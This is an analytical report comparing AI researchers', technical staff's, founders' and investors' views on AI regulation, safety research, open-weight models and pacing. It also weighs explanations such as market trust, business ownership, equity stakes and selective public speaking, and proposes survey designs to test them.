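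Sacks weakened his own regulatory capture argument when he said that slowing down would let competitors catch up and reduce the leaders' margins. If so, a real slowdown would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than anyone, and his argument only works if they expect no slowdown or expect to write the rules so that smaller rivals suffer more. Amodei denies the latter. In an August post, he said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting them altogether. The July statement doesn't settle this, because it proposes no specific rule that one could check for exemptions.

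The other two hosts had milder or less specific complaints. Chamath Palihapitiya called the statement a more elegant attempt at regulatory capture than earlier ones. David Friedberg doubted that the companies' leaders were scheming. He thinks they sincerely believe only they can guide humanity through the arrival of AI, and he objects to their self-importance. He expects thousands of people working on cyber defense, biodefense and open-source software to find ways to protect the public, as people have done with earlier technologies.

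Five investors are too few to represent investors generally, especially when four of them share a podcast. They mostly attacked the companies and their chief executives, and said much less about the hundreds of engineers and researchers on the list. Their comments show a sharp disagreement between some prominent investors and the leaders of the two largest frontier companies, several of whom are founders. On pacing, at least, grouping founders with investors and separating them from researchers would hide the clearest division in the evidence.

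## How to compare the groups on the same question

People who compare researchers with investors often set a survey percentage beside a quotation. For example, 70% of researchers want safety research to have a higher priority, while Andreessen and Horowitz call bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. Both facts are accurate, but comparing them can make two groups that privately agree look far apart.

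Suppose there are 1,000 researchers and 1,000 investors, and in each group 600 people want more regulation of AI and 400 don't. A pollster surveys the researchers anonymously and correctly reports 60% support. Nobody surveys the investors, so a journalist reads their public statements instead. Investors who oppose regulation might protect companies they own by speaking, and 20 of the 400 do. Investors who favor it would risk annoying the founders they hope to fund, and only 3 of the 600 speak. The journalist finds 23 statements, of which 3 (13%) favor regulation, and reports a gap of 47 points, even though the two groups hold the same views.

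More generally, let *p* be the share of a group in favor, and suppose opponents are *k* times as likely as supporters to speak in public. The share of public statements in favor is then

*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

In the example, *k* is 10. Nobody knows *k* for real investors, so we can't convert their statements into a percentage, even by collecting more of them. Comparing a researchers' open letter with an anonymous poll of investors can produce the same error in the opposite direction.

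The example assumes that everyone who speaks is sincere and that the rest stay quiet. Executives sometimes stay quiet about strong opinions. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) describes a Yale poll of 70 executives, who said in private that several White House policies had hurt their companies and might be illegal. Business leaders said little in public because they feared retribution from the president. An investor who wanted stricter AI rules than the administration did would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

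### Researchers in different workplaces

A survey in which university and company researchers answer the same question comes closest to a fair test. It leaves out founders and investors, but it shows how much company researchers' views differ from university researchers' views when the wording, date and anonymity are the same.

The largest difference is about trust in companies. In the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. If the sample included roughly 200 company experts, this 21-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a difference of more than 8 points. The figure for all experts was 55%, which suggests that university experts outnumbered company experts by about three to one. Pew's overall results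 therefore mostly describe academics. With equal numbers from both sectors, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

People who distrust companies don't necessarily support regulation, though, because regulation requires some trust in the government. University and company experts had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 53% of all experts had little or no confidence in it. Pew's chapter on regulation breaks down answers by workplace for these two questions, but not for the more direct question of whether the government will do too much or too little. These figures therefore don't show whether company experts are somewhat less keen on new rules, though that would be a reasonable guess.

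In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should train models only on text or images whose creators had given explicit permission. The difference is not statistically significant. Industry researchers' support is notable because the rule would cost AI companies a great deal, but "industry" here covers any firm, and most firms don't train large models.

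Industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%), and almost none named harm to the environment. The sectors gave similar answers on several other questions, including whether most people understand AI's potential risks and whether computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

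These results, and Zhang and colleagues' finding that the two sectors agreed about how openly to share research, suggest that company researchers think better of companies than academics do but want similar things in practice. That conclusion rests on only two practices, neither of which is central to the current debate. It may also not hold for researchers at frontier companies, since a "company researcher" in these surveys could work on fraud detection at a bank.

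### What executives and investors say when someone asks

Chief executives, founders and investors have been questioned in several polls, but most of these polls cover topics related to AI policy rather than AI policy itself.

The best-known example is a Yale poll of 119 chief executives from June 2023, which Egan reported for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. In it, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, 8% said in five years, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% median chance of extinction that AI researchers give. They make the executives look far more alarmed, but someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully say that AI "could" destroy humanity. The reported options also left out anyone who expects the danger in 30 years.

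The poll's second question is even harder to use because published accounts of the results conflict. Egan reports that 42% thought the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% thought it wasn't. Chief Executive, a magazine for business leaders, reports nearly the opposite, that 42% thought AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% thought it couldn't. The respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola and Xerox, so most of them probably buy AI and few founded a company that makes it. Neither account mentions a question about rules.

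Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor behind that poll, also surveyed about 200 heads of large companies, and 85% wanted stronger government regulation of social media, according to Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation*. This is good evidence that executives don't oppose regulation as such, but weak evidence of founders' views on AI regulation, because it's much easier to support rules for somebody else's product.

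Investors in the most recent poll seem surprisingly favorable to caution. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of 56 venture investors thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the research lead's article in ImpactAlpha, adds that 84% were concerned about AI disempowering the people who use it. Only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good.

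There are two problems with reading this as support for regulation. First, the survey's organizers promote responsible investing, and they recruited at least some respondents through an open call in the newsletter of one organizer, Reframe Venture. Investors who subscribe to such a newsletter are probably more interested in responsible AI than most. The organizers had 50 answers when they asked readers to help them reach 100, and they finished with 56. Second, the questions are about what makes money. An investor can think that careful companies will win customers and conclude that no law is needed to make them careful. According to ImpactAlpha's article, however, uncertainty about future rules frustrated investors more than the cost of complying, which suggests that some would accept clear rules.

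Other investor polls have the same limitation. In a 2025 PitchBook survey summarized by Finextra, the share of venture investors with regulatory concerns fell from 55% to 39%, but the question treated regulation as an obstacle to adopting technology. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes a study of institutions that invest in venture funds, in which 75% saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term risk to their investments. Those institutions might want companies, funds or governments to deal with that risk.

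Founders in Europe have been asked more directly about regulation, though not about AI rules. In a 2025 report by the investment firm Atomico, almost 70% called the regulatory environment too restrictive and 18% called it supportive, according to capital-riesgo.es. Labor regulation was among their main complaints, as it was for American founders in 2017. The whole survey covered more than 2,500 people, including investors as well as founders, according to Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico’s State of European Tech report* (2025). A separate survey of small technology companies, covered in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, asked about AI rules. One third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had not. These answers show how the rules affected products, but a founder who removed features could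 still think the rules worthwhile.

Pollsters could compare the groups fairly easily by asking random samples of founders, venture investors and AI researchers Pew's question about too much or too little regulation in the same month. The 2017 survey showed that founders respond about as often as researchers do. With 600 answers from each group, the margin of sampling error on the difference between two groups would be about 6 points. Nonresponse bias would remain, but it would at least affect both groups being compared.

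### The same request to companies and investors

Companies and investors did answer the same question in one source, although their answers are public positions. In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, and it later published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely for *The People Have Spoken* and used a language model to classify all 10,068.

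Venture firms were the most opposed to regulation. True Ventures argued against making developers pay for harm that others cause with their models, and called mandatory impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI instead of setting rules for developers in advance. But investors also asked for public money. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), their US trade body, wanted the federal government to keep giving startups research grants, and the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst wanted more spending on training and applied research.

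The large companies disagreed with one another. Carvão and colleagues place OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the companies that put speed first, and Microsoft and IBM among those that favor voluntary standards. Anthropic was the exception, saying the government should require developers to test their models if evidence showed that the models posed critical national security risks.

This comparison is better than most because every organization answered the same request within about five weeks. However, the request came from an administration that had just ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so companies had a reason to stress speed and leave out any rules they might accept. The positions have also changed since then. Revell (2026) reported in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* that by September 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft were raising alarms about AI safety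 alongside Anthropic.

The responses can't show what researchers think. Carvão and colleagues put 9,318 of the 9,583 usable comments in a single category, "civil society", which includes universities, PepsiCo and private citizens. They moved a Microsoft engineer's personal comment there too. This was sensible for their purposes, but it makes it impossible to separate technical staff from everyone else. The closest thing to a researchers' position is the response from a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The committee asked for documentation that would let users and oversight bodies trace how an AI system reached a result, and for ways to compensate or otherwise help people harmed by AI systems.

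### The policies side by side

The table sorts the evidence by policy and group. "Indirect" marks evidence about a closely related question. "No data" means none of the evidence compared here covers that group, though a survey may exist elsewhere.

| Policy | Researchers | Technical staff | Founders | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research | Survey: 70% want a higher priority (2023) | No data | Letter, indirect: Altman and others call AI extinction risk a global priority (2023) | Survey, indirect: over 90% of 56 see a market for responsible-AI tools (2025–26) |
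| Regulation in general | Survey: 56% worry more about too little than too much (2024) | No data | Survey, indirect: 79% reject tight regulation of business (2017) | Statements: most want light rules (2025–26) |
| Whistleblower protection | No data | Letter: 13 current and former employees ask companies for it (2024) | Statement, indirect: Altman embarrassed by OpenAI's exit terms (2024) | No data |
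| Limits on open-weight models | Survey, indirect: most want advanced models open source (2024) | No data | Statements: Huang and Amodei oppose a ban, Amodei wants mandatory testing (2026) | Letter: several large firms oppose restrictions (2026) |
| Federal override of state laws | No data | No data | Statements and donations: split over how much to override (2025–26) | Letters and donations: strong support (2025–26) |
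| Pacing | Survey, indirect: 35% want slower progress, 38% faster (2023) | Letter: over 1,000 employees of all kinds want the means to slow down (2026) | Letter and statements: Amodei and Altman in favor, Huang against (2026) | Statements: five critics (2026) |

The best-supported gap is between researchers and venture investors on regulation in general. Of the experts the Pew Research Center surveyed, 56% worried more about too little regulation and 21% were unsure, so at most 23% worried more about too much. Among companies answering the same request, venture firms were the most opposed to regulation. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly clear, but its size is unknown because the evidence on investors still consists of statements. Founders are harder to place because their answers in the 2017 survey were mixed.

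Researchers and investors seem to differ little on open-weight models, or at least less than people usually assume. Most researchers in the London survey favored open source, as the investors do, though some might change their minds about a model that could help make a biological weapon. The disagreement between companies is clearer. In 2025 Meta opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted them for certain model weights. Carvão and colleagues also count Amazon among the opponents of openness, but the passage they quote is about cyber defense, and Amazon signed the open-weights letter a year later.

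Companies also disagree about federal override, and in June 2025 a founder and the investors' trade body took opposing positions on the same proposal. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws, while NVCA (2025) wrote to the Senate majority leader in strong support of it. AI accounted for 64.5% of US venture investment by value that year, according to NVCA's *Artificial Intelligence*. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for an override in their responses to the White House, so Amodei's opposition doesn't show that founders as a group disagree with investors.

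The founders of the two largest frontier companies may now be more willing to slow down than the typical researcher was a few years ago. Researchers were split about speed in 2023. In the London survey a year later, 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Those who disagreed could have been happy with the current speed, so the result doesn't show that 40% wanted a slowdown. Worry and a wish for speed can also go together. Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%).

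Amodei and Altman agree with the employees who signed the pacing letter, while Huang and some investors oppose a slowdown. The visible division on this policy is therefore between companies rather than between founders and their staff.

Founders and researchers have both called for more attention to AI's dangers. In 2023 Altman and Geoffrey Hinton signed the same one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This suggests that researchers and founders, at least those of frontier companies, disagree little about safety research, but signing a sentence about priorities is much easier than paying for the research. It would be better to ask both groups what share of an AI company's computing power should go to safety.

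There is no evidence on researchers' views of federal override of state laws, and inferring them from researchers' support for regulation would be risky. A researcher who wants strict rules might prefer one national law to 50 state ones, or might oppose any override because Congress could replace the state laws with nothing. A useful survey would ask separately about override with a national law and override without one. On whistleblower protection, the only direct evidence comes from the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter.

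## How to test explanations of the gap

Technology founders seem to dislike regulation partly because they trust markets, even in matters unrelated to their own industry. This is the best-tested explanation of their views, but it implies that the gap between founders and engineers should be small, because computer science students share much of that trust before they start work.

The other explanations predict a gap, but nobody has tested them properly on people who work in AI. The most useful studies cover founders in 2017, small business owners, and English adults who received £50 to invest. These studies mostly concern founders or business owners, but the best-supported gap is between researchers and venture investors over regulation in general.

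### Founders who trusted markets first

Broockman and colleagues argue that people form general attitudes, or predispositions, early in life and mostly keep them. These attitudes influence which careers people choose, so an industry can attract people who already think alike. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein, one of the three researchers, describes a less flattering interpretation, that tech leaders are "opportunistically liberal". If so, they would object to rules that cost them money and care much less about other rules.

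To tell these explanations apart, the team asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, known as "surge pricing". They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% called Uber's practice fair and 96% the florists'. Among the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans called surge pricing fair, and majorities of both parties called the florists' practice unfair. Founders gain nothing from higher flower prices, so their answers are good evidence that they hold a principle rather than just following self-interest, though calling a price fair isn't quite the same as opposing a rule against it. Founders were also about as likely to want to weaken public-sector unions (72%) as private-sector ones (76%), although public-sector unions don't bargain with their companies.

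Another experiment gave a less tidy result. The team asked whether government regulation does more harm than good, and randomly varied which industry the question named. These are the averages implied by their regressions, on a scale from 1 to 4 where higher scores mean more hostility to regulation:

| Industry named | Tech founders and CEOs | Democrats in the public | Democratic donors |
|---|---|---|---|
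| None ("business") | 2.61 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| Technology | 2.89 | 2.77 | 2.13 |
| Finance | 2.11 | 2.38 | 1.35 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.24 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

Naming technology in the question changed the founders' answers about as much as other Democrats' answers, so the founders don't seem to have singled out their own industry for protection. But when the question named finance, founders became more favorable to regulation than ordinary Democrats were, which a general distrust of regulation doesn't predict. Perhaps founders have more faith in markets where new companies compete than in markets run by large banks.

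In March 2018 the team gave the same questionnaire to Stanford undergraduates. Among computer science majors, 57% wanted the government to tax the wealthy but not regulate business tightly, compared with 60% of founders and 39% of biology majors. The computer science students also answered like founders on the questions about Uber and florists. On labor unions they answered like other Democrats, perhaps because few of them had experience with unions.

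The students could have been thinking of their future interests, as Broockman and colleagues acknowledge, but that would hardly explain why they supported taxing the wealthy. Keskintürk (2026), in *The Politics of Aspiration*, analyzed surveys of 9.5 million American students who answered before their first college classes. Political ideology divided their career plans about as much as their families' social and economic background did, so people's views affect their choice of career before they start work in it. But the paper also cites research in which students' politics changed differently depending on what they studied. The Stanford students had already chosen their majors, so some of the difference could have come from their courses.

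Most computer science graduates become employees, not founders, so the student survey, taken at face value, predicts that technical staff share the founders' dislike of tight regulation. Predisposition would then explain why founders differ from other Democrats, but not why they differ from their own engineers. It could still explain both differences if the most pro-market students are the ones who start companies. AI researchers may also differ from computer science graduates in general, since 71% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey have PhDs. Nobody seems to have followed the students into their careers to find out.

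Studies of tech workers don't settle this either. In the Institute for Futures Studies interview *Unique values among workers in tech*, the political scientist Niels Selling says that only employees in arts and entertainment are more liberal than American tech workers. He attributes this to the profession rather than the companies, which fits the idea that the work attracts like-minded people. But tech had the fourth-largest ideological gap between leaders and employees among 18 sectors. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* similarly argues that tech workers' organizing breaks with their leaders' distrust of the state. Neither source separates regulation from the rest of politics, though people can be liberal about taxes and conservative about regulation, as the founders are.

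### What running a firm does

Running a company could turn people against regulation, whatever they thought before. Employees see a labor law mostly as protection, but their employers have to do the paperwork and risk being sued.

Malhotra, Margalit and Shi (2025), in *The Politics of Small Business Owners*, tested this on people who had applied for a US government loan program during the pandemic. In early 2024 they surveyed 701 current and former owners and compared them with 1,586 people who had never owned a business. On a party scale from 0 (strong Democrat) to 100 (strong Republican), owners with employees scored 17.7 points higher than people who had never owned a business. Adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics reduced the difference to 10.2 points. Owners without employees were no more Republican than non-owners.

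People who start businesses might simply be more conservative to begin with. The researchers made several checks on this:

- People who had inherited or taken over a business, and so had made less of a choice to become owners, leaned at least as far toward the Republicans as people who had started one.
- Current owners were 11.7 points more Republican than non-owners, but former owners only 2.2 points.
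- Owners were more willing to take risks and more individualistic than other people, but neither trait predicted their party.
- Among primary care doctors, those who practiced alone, and so probably owned their practice, were 5.2 points more likely to be registered Republicans, or 2.5 points after adjustment.

Attitudes to regulation seemed to account for the whole difference. Among people with the same views on regulation, owners were no more Republican than non-owners. When asked to explain their party in their own words, 31% of Republican owners with employees mentioned regulation or the size of government, compared with about 12% of other Republicans. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that owning a business itself makes people more opposed to regulation, and that differences in who becomes an owner can't fully explain the pattern.

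They also call their work mainly descriptive, and the evidence that experience comes first is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 0.32% of the owners they invited ended up in the sample. Their index of regulation attitudes mixes what people have experienced with what they want the government to do, because the two couldn't be separated in the data. Someone who already dislikes regulation will probably notice it and complain about it more. People who inherited a business may also have adopted their parents' politics. The small difference between former owners and non-owners fits self-interest at least as well as a lasting change of outlook.

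If running a firm changes people's views on regulation, it should affect technology founders, whose companies in the 2017 survey typically had about 100 employees. It would also explain a gap between founders and their staff, which predisposition doesn't easily explain. But it can't be the only cause, because the Stanford students had mostly the same attitudes without having run a firm. It also doesn't explain investors' views well. If former owners lose most of their hostility to regulation, investors who used to run startups should have become less hostile, yet venture firms are among the strongest critics of AI rules. They may stay hostile because they hear about compliance problems from the companies they fund. The small business survey doesn't help, since its breakdown by industry includes only seven owners of information technology businesses.

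### Money at stake

Founders and investors own a lot of stock, and owning even trivial amounts can change people's politics. Margalit and Shayo ran an experiment with a national sample in England for *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. They randomly chose 1,560 of 2,700 adults to receive £50 to invest over six weeks, as they explain in VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. Some traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. Others traded with pretend money, or bet on assets tied to the results of American sports teams.

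The participants who invested real money in shares moved to the right on economic fairness and inequality, by 11–14% of the distance between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved right on market regulation and taxes. Investing pretend money had no detectable effect, and investing in sports assets had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The overall shift in values largely lasted for at least a year.

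Margalit and Shayo's experiment is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations because it used random assignment. People's investment returns made little difference, so greed doesn't seem to have been the cause. Margalit and Shayo think that trading made markets more familiar and easier to trust. If so, their result is closer to the predisposition explanation than to the idea that people protect their wealth, and the views of engineers who own shares should shift in the same direction as those of founders.

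Financial self-interest predicts that some engineers will oppose regulation even more strongly than investors do. An engineer might have 80% of her wealth in her employer's shares. A rule that cuts the company's value by 10% would then cost her 8% of her wealth, while an investor with 5% of his wealth in the same company would lose 0.5%.

The little evidence we have on technical staff doesn't fit this explanation well. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticize OpenAI. Hundreds of Anthropic and OpenAI employees later signed a 2026 letter asking the government to prepare ways of slowing the industry that pays them. But one man's decision proves little about his colleagues, and we don't know how much equity the letter's signers hold. They may also have expected a slowdown to be unlikely, or to affect competitors just as much.

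Founders who ask for rules are also a problem for this explanation. Amodei presumably has far more money at stake than his staff, yet he wants mandatory testing and outside evaluators. He could be acting against his interests, or the rules could help Anthropic against its competitors.

Financial stakes probably explain political spending better than they explain opinions. A founder who would lose $500 million from a new law has good reason to spend $25 million fighting it. An engineer who would lose $300,000 can't do much about the law, so her opinion of it won't affect her finances.

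### Rules that hurt rivals more

A company can profit from regulatory capture even when the new rule raises its own costs. Suppose a testing requirement costs a frontier company $20 million a year but keeps out startups that would have taken $50 million of its annual profits. The company gains $30 million a year. Its founders and employees with shares gain too, while the startups' investors lose. If the rule exempts small companies, the frontier company pays the $20 million without getting the benefit.

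This explanation predicts that people will divide by what their company sells rather than by their role in it. That fits the debate over pacing, where the leaders and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic took one side and Nvidia's founder took the other, and it fits the dispute between Anthropic and startups over distillation even better. It may also help explain why most AI researchers favor open source, since many academics need models they can download and study.

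Malhotra and colleagues cite Trebbi and Zhang's finding that the burden of compliance in the US increases with a company's number of employees up to about 500 and then falls. This supports the idea that large companies cope better than medium-sized ones, but it suggests that regulation in general is hardest on companies with several hundred employees rather than the tiny startups that investors usually talk about. AI rules could work differently, especially if they require expensive tests from anyone who trains a model.

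Two facts seem to conflict with the explanation that the gap comes from competition between frontier companies and startups. Anthropic says it tries to exempt smaller companies from the rules it proposes, and OpenAI's president funds the same super PAC network as the leading startup investors. But those investors may be protecting their stakes in frontier companies, since some have invested in OpenAI.

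Self-interest is hard to refute as an explanation because it can account for almost any position after the fact. One can claim that a frontier company supports a rule to burden its rivals or opposes it to avoid the cost. A fair test would require specifying in advance who gains from a particular rule, and exemptions for small companies offer the best opportunity for one. If startup investors object to a licensing rule but drop the objection once it exempts startups, their business position probably explains the objection.

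### One step away from the technology

Investors might also worry less than researchers because they know less about how AI systems fail. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued that the people most certain about a technology are one step away from the research: they rely on the technology and are committed to it, but didn't produce the knowledge behind it. Those who did are fairly uncertain, because they know how much judgment went into their results. Complete outsiders are also less certain, especially if they distrust the institutions behind the technology. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty that runs from producers to outsiders.

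In missile guidance, which MacKenzie had studied earlier, an engineer who runs the tests knows which assumptions went into an accuracy figure, while an officer who plans around the missile may see only the figure. Similarly, an AI researcher who has tried to make a model refuse dangerous requests knows how often that fails, but an investor may see only a good score on a safety test.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, doubted that AI could have any positive effect on people's lives. Because the public is further from the research, these results count against the conclusion that O'Donovan and colleagues, who cite MacKenzie, draw from their survey, that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. The results fit the right-hand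 side of MacKenzie's graph, but the survey has no separate group of investors or founders, who would belong in the middle.

The London team asked respondents how much of their job involved AI, so they could have run a narrower test by checking whether people who worked on AI most of the time were less certain than the rest. They don't report that comparison. They do show that researchers have many different worries, but members of a group can disagree about what to worry about even if each is sure of their own answer.

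*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) surveys people closer to the middle of the graph, comparing 171 software developers who use AI coding agents with 65 who don't. Developers with more experience of agents were less likely to think AI coding was overhyped and more likely to trust the agent over themselves. MacKenzie would expect this of committed users. But people who trust agents may use them more, and the trust may be justified, since the agents have become very good. The survey doesn't compare these developers with the people who build the agents.

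People who produce knowledge aren't always the best judges of it either. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists they work with, and found that modelers were sometimes less able than users to see their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate producers from users. The same is true in AI, where an engineer at a frontier company may build one part of a model and only use the rest. An investor who has watched 50 companies promise reliable products could be more skeptical of those promises than the engineers who made them.

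Nobody seems to have measured the certainty trough for AI investors. A study would need to separate confidence that AI will become extremely powerful from confidence that companies can control it. Investors and frontier engineers may share the first kind, but perhaps only investors have the second, which matters more for regulation. Researchers could ask all the groups how likely it is that a leading company's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, and what range of answers they consider plausible. If MacKenzie's idea applies, investors should give narrower ranges than the people who build and test the safeguards.

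### Party politics

Another possibility is that people take their views on AI from their political party. If most researchers are Democrats and the most prominent investors have moved toward the Republicans, the two groups could disagree about AI regulation for the same reasons they disagree about environmental rules.

The 2017 survey is evidence against a simple partisan explanation. Most founders were Democrats then, and those who called themselves Democrats were more hostile to regulation than other Democrats. Founders' politics may have changed since. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, suggested that tech elites were becoming more conservative on other issues too. He pointed to their objections to COVID lockdowns and limits on free speech, and to the industry's growing hostility toward the Biden administration, which had sued Google over competition. He said he had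 no survey evidence of this shift.

Comparing Europe with the United States could test whether American party politics causes the gap over AI. If it does, the gap between researchers and investors should be much smaller in Europe. Some of tech workers' political views do seem to vary by country. *Let that sink in*, a study based on two international surveys, found that tech workers elsewhere mostly shared the cultural liberalism of American tech workers, but not their economic preferences or distrust of the establishment. It also found that software developers had more extreme preferences than other people in tech. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) found that European tech workers were liberal but not a completely distinct or uniform group.

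The parties' positions on AI are also too unsettled to explain much of the gap. The federal whistleblower bill has supporters in both parties, and the Trump administration opposed burdensome AI rules but then forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. Party probably affects how investors talk about regulation and which officials they try to please, but it's a poor guide to whether someone supports independent audits.

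### Who speaks in public

Investors who oppose AI rules may be more likely to speak publicly than those who favor them, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

The five investors' criticisms of the pacing letter are weak evidence of what investors in general think. Suppose half of all investors supported the letter. If supporters and critics were equally likely to comment, the chance that five independent comments would all be critical is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If critics were ten times as likely to comment, ten of every eleven comments would be critical, and the chance would rise to about 62%. The 3% figure is also too low, because four of the five investors share a podcast and their comments weren't independent.

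Selective speaking can't explain why founders rejected tight regulation in 2017, because that survey was anonymous. There is no comparable survey of investors, so selective speaking could explain a little of their gap with researchers or most of it.

### Predictions and findings

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit or is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in markets | Founders oppose regulation beyond their own industry, and engineers mostly agree | Founders defend florists' prices, and computer science students answer like founders | Founders were keener than ordinary Democrats to regulate finance |
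| Running a firm | Employers oppose regulation more than staff do, and former owners less than current ones | Small business owners with employees are more Republican, apparently because of regulation | Students already share founders' views, and investors who once ran startups remain hostile |
| Financial stake | People with more equity oppose regulation more, including staff | Investing £50 in shares moved people to the right | Some founders and staff support rules, and nobody has recorded how much equity the staff have |
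| Business position | People divide by what their company sells | Disputes over distillation and pacing | OpenAI's president and startup investors fund the same network |
| Distance from the technology | Investors are more certain than researchers that AI is under control | Developers who use coding agents more also trust them more | No data on investors |
| Party politics | Views on AI follow party and differ less outside the US | Tech leaders and employees differ in ideology | Founders who were Democrats opposed regulation in 2017 |
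| Who speaks | The gap shrinks in anonymous surveys | Founders gave mixed answers in 2017 | Most founders still rejected tight regulation, and there is no similar survey of investors |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Trust in markets is the best explanation of why founders differ from other Democrats. For the gap between researchers and investors, business position and selective speaking seem more promising, mainly because the other explanations either predict that engineers would agree with founders or aren't supported by any data on investors.

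A single survey of technical staff, founders and investors could test explanations of the gap much better if it recorded each person's current and past roles, whether they have ever employed anyone, their technical background, their political party, and their equity both in dollars and as a share of their wealth. Researchers would need this information to compare, for example, an engineer and a founder with similar equity, or investors who have trained AI models with investors who haven't.

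Finer comparisons would be difficult even with a large survey. If 600 technical staff answered, half with high equity and half with low, the margin of sampling error on the difference between the groups would be about 8 percentage points. People with a lot of equity also tend to have joined early, and early employees may have been unusually worried about AI or unusually excited by it, so a difference between the groups wouldn't prove that equity caused it.

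A survey could test these explanations by randomly varying the wording of its questions, as in the florist experiment. Half of the respondents could see a licensing rule that covers every AI developer, and the other half the same rule with an exemption for small companies. The exemption should remove most of startup investors' opposition if they care mainly about their companies' position, but make little difference if they distrust regulation in general. The survey could also ask about licensing in an unrelated industry, such as pesticides, to see whether people object to licensing itself or only to licensing AI.

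Asking the same people again later would be an even better test. Some engineers will leave to start companies, some founders will become investors, and some staff will sell their shares. If an engineer turns against regulation a year after hiring her first employees, that supports the experience explanation, but if she already opposed it at her old job, that supports predisposition. If employees become more favorable to regulation soon after they sell their shares, their earlier opposition was probably due partly to their financial stake.

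## How to test whether technical staff moderate their firms' politics

AI company staff have made their employers back down at least twice, when Google gave up a military contract in 2018 and when OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman in 2023. Neither decision was about regulation. Staff at several companies publicly supported a California AI bill in 2024, but the companies that opposed it continued to do so. There is therefore little evidence that technical staff make AI companies less hostile to regulation.

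### What would count as moderation

Moderation means that a company takes a less anti-regulation position than it would have taken without pressure from its staff. Nobody can observe what the company would have done otherwise, so a test has to rely on things that people can observe. Staff probably moderated a company if:

- its position moved toward theirs after they acted;
- no customer, court, government or commercial motive explains the move better;
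- the move lasted, for which two years seems a reasonable minimum.

Rival motives matter because companies often reverse decisions even when staff don't protest. Suppose companies reverse 20 of every 100 controversial decisions when staff stay quiet, because customers complain or a deal falls through, and 30 of every 100 when staff protest. Protests then cause only 10 of those 30 reversals, although all 30 look like victories for staff.

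The test can also miss influence. A company that expects a protest may never propose what its staff would object to, or it may move away from its staff's position but less far than its leaders wanted. "Did not move" therefore means only that no visible move toward the staff followed.

Most of the cases below concern a company's own conduct, such as which contracts it signs, rather than which laws it supports. They are still useful because staff who can't change a contract that newspapers are covering will probably find it even harder to change their company's lobbying, which most of them never see.

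### How staff can press a company

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organization can object, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily leave. But Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses its best critics.

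Employees have more influence over a company when their skills are scarce. A frontier company can replace a recruiter fairly easily, but few people can design a large training run, so a threat to quit from 20 of them may matter more than a petition from 1,000 other employees. The company also has to consider potential hires, who may prefer an employer with a better reputation.

When an employee tells a journalist about a secret contract, customers and politicians may press the company too. Such a leak can make a staff protest far more effective, but it also makes the result harder to attribute to staff.

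Staff can also donate to candidates or to their company's political action committee (PAC). Unlike a super PAC, a company's PAC may give money directly to candidates, but it must raise that money from voluntary donations, mostly by employees. *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (Li 2018) found that these donors give less when the PAC supports the party they oppose, so they have some influence over it.

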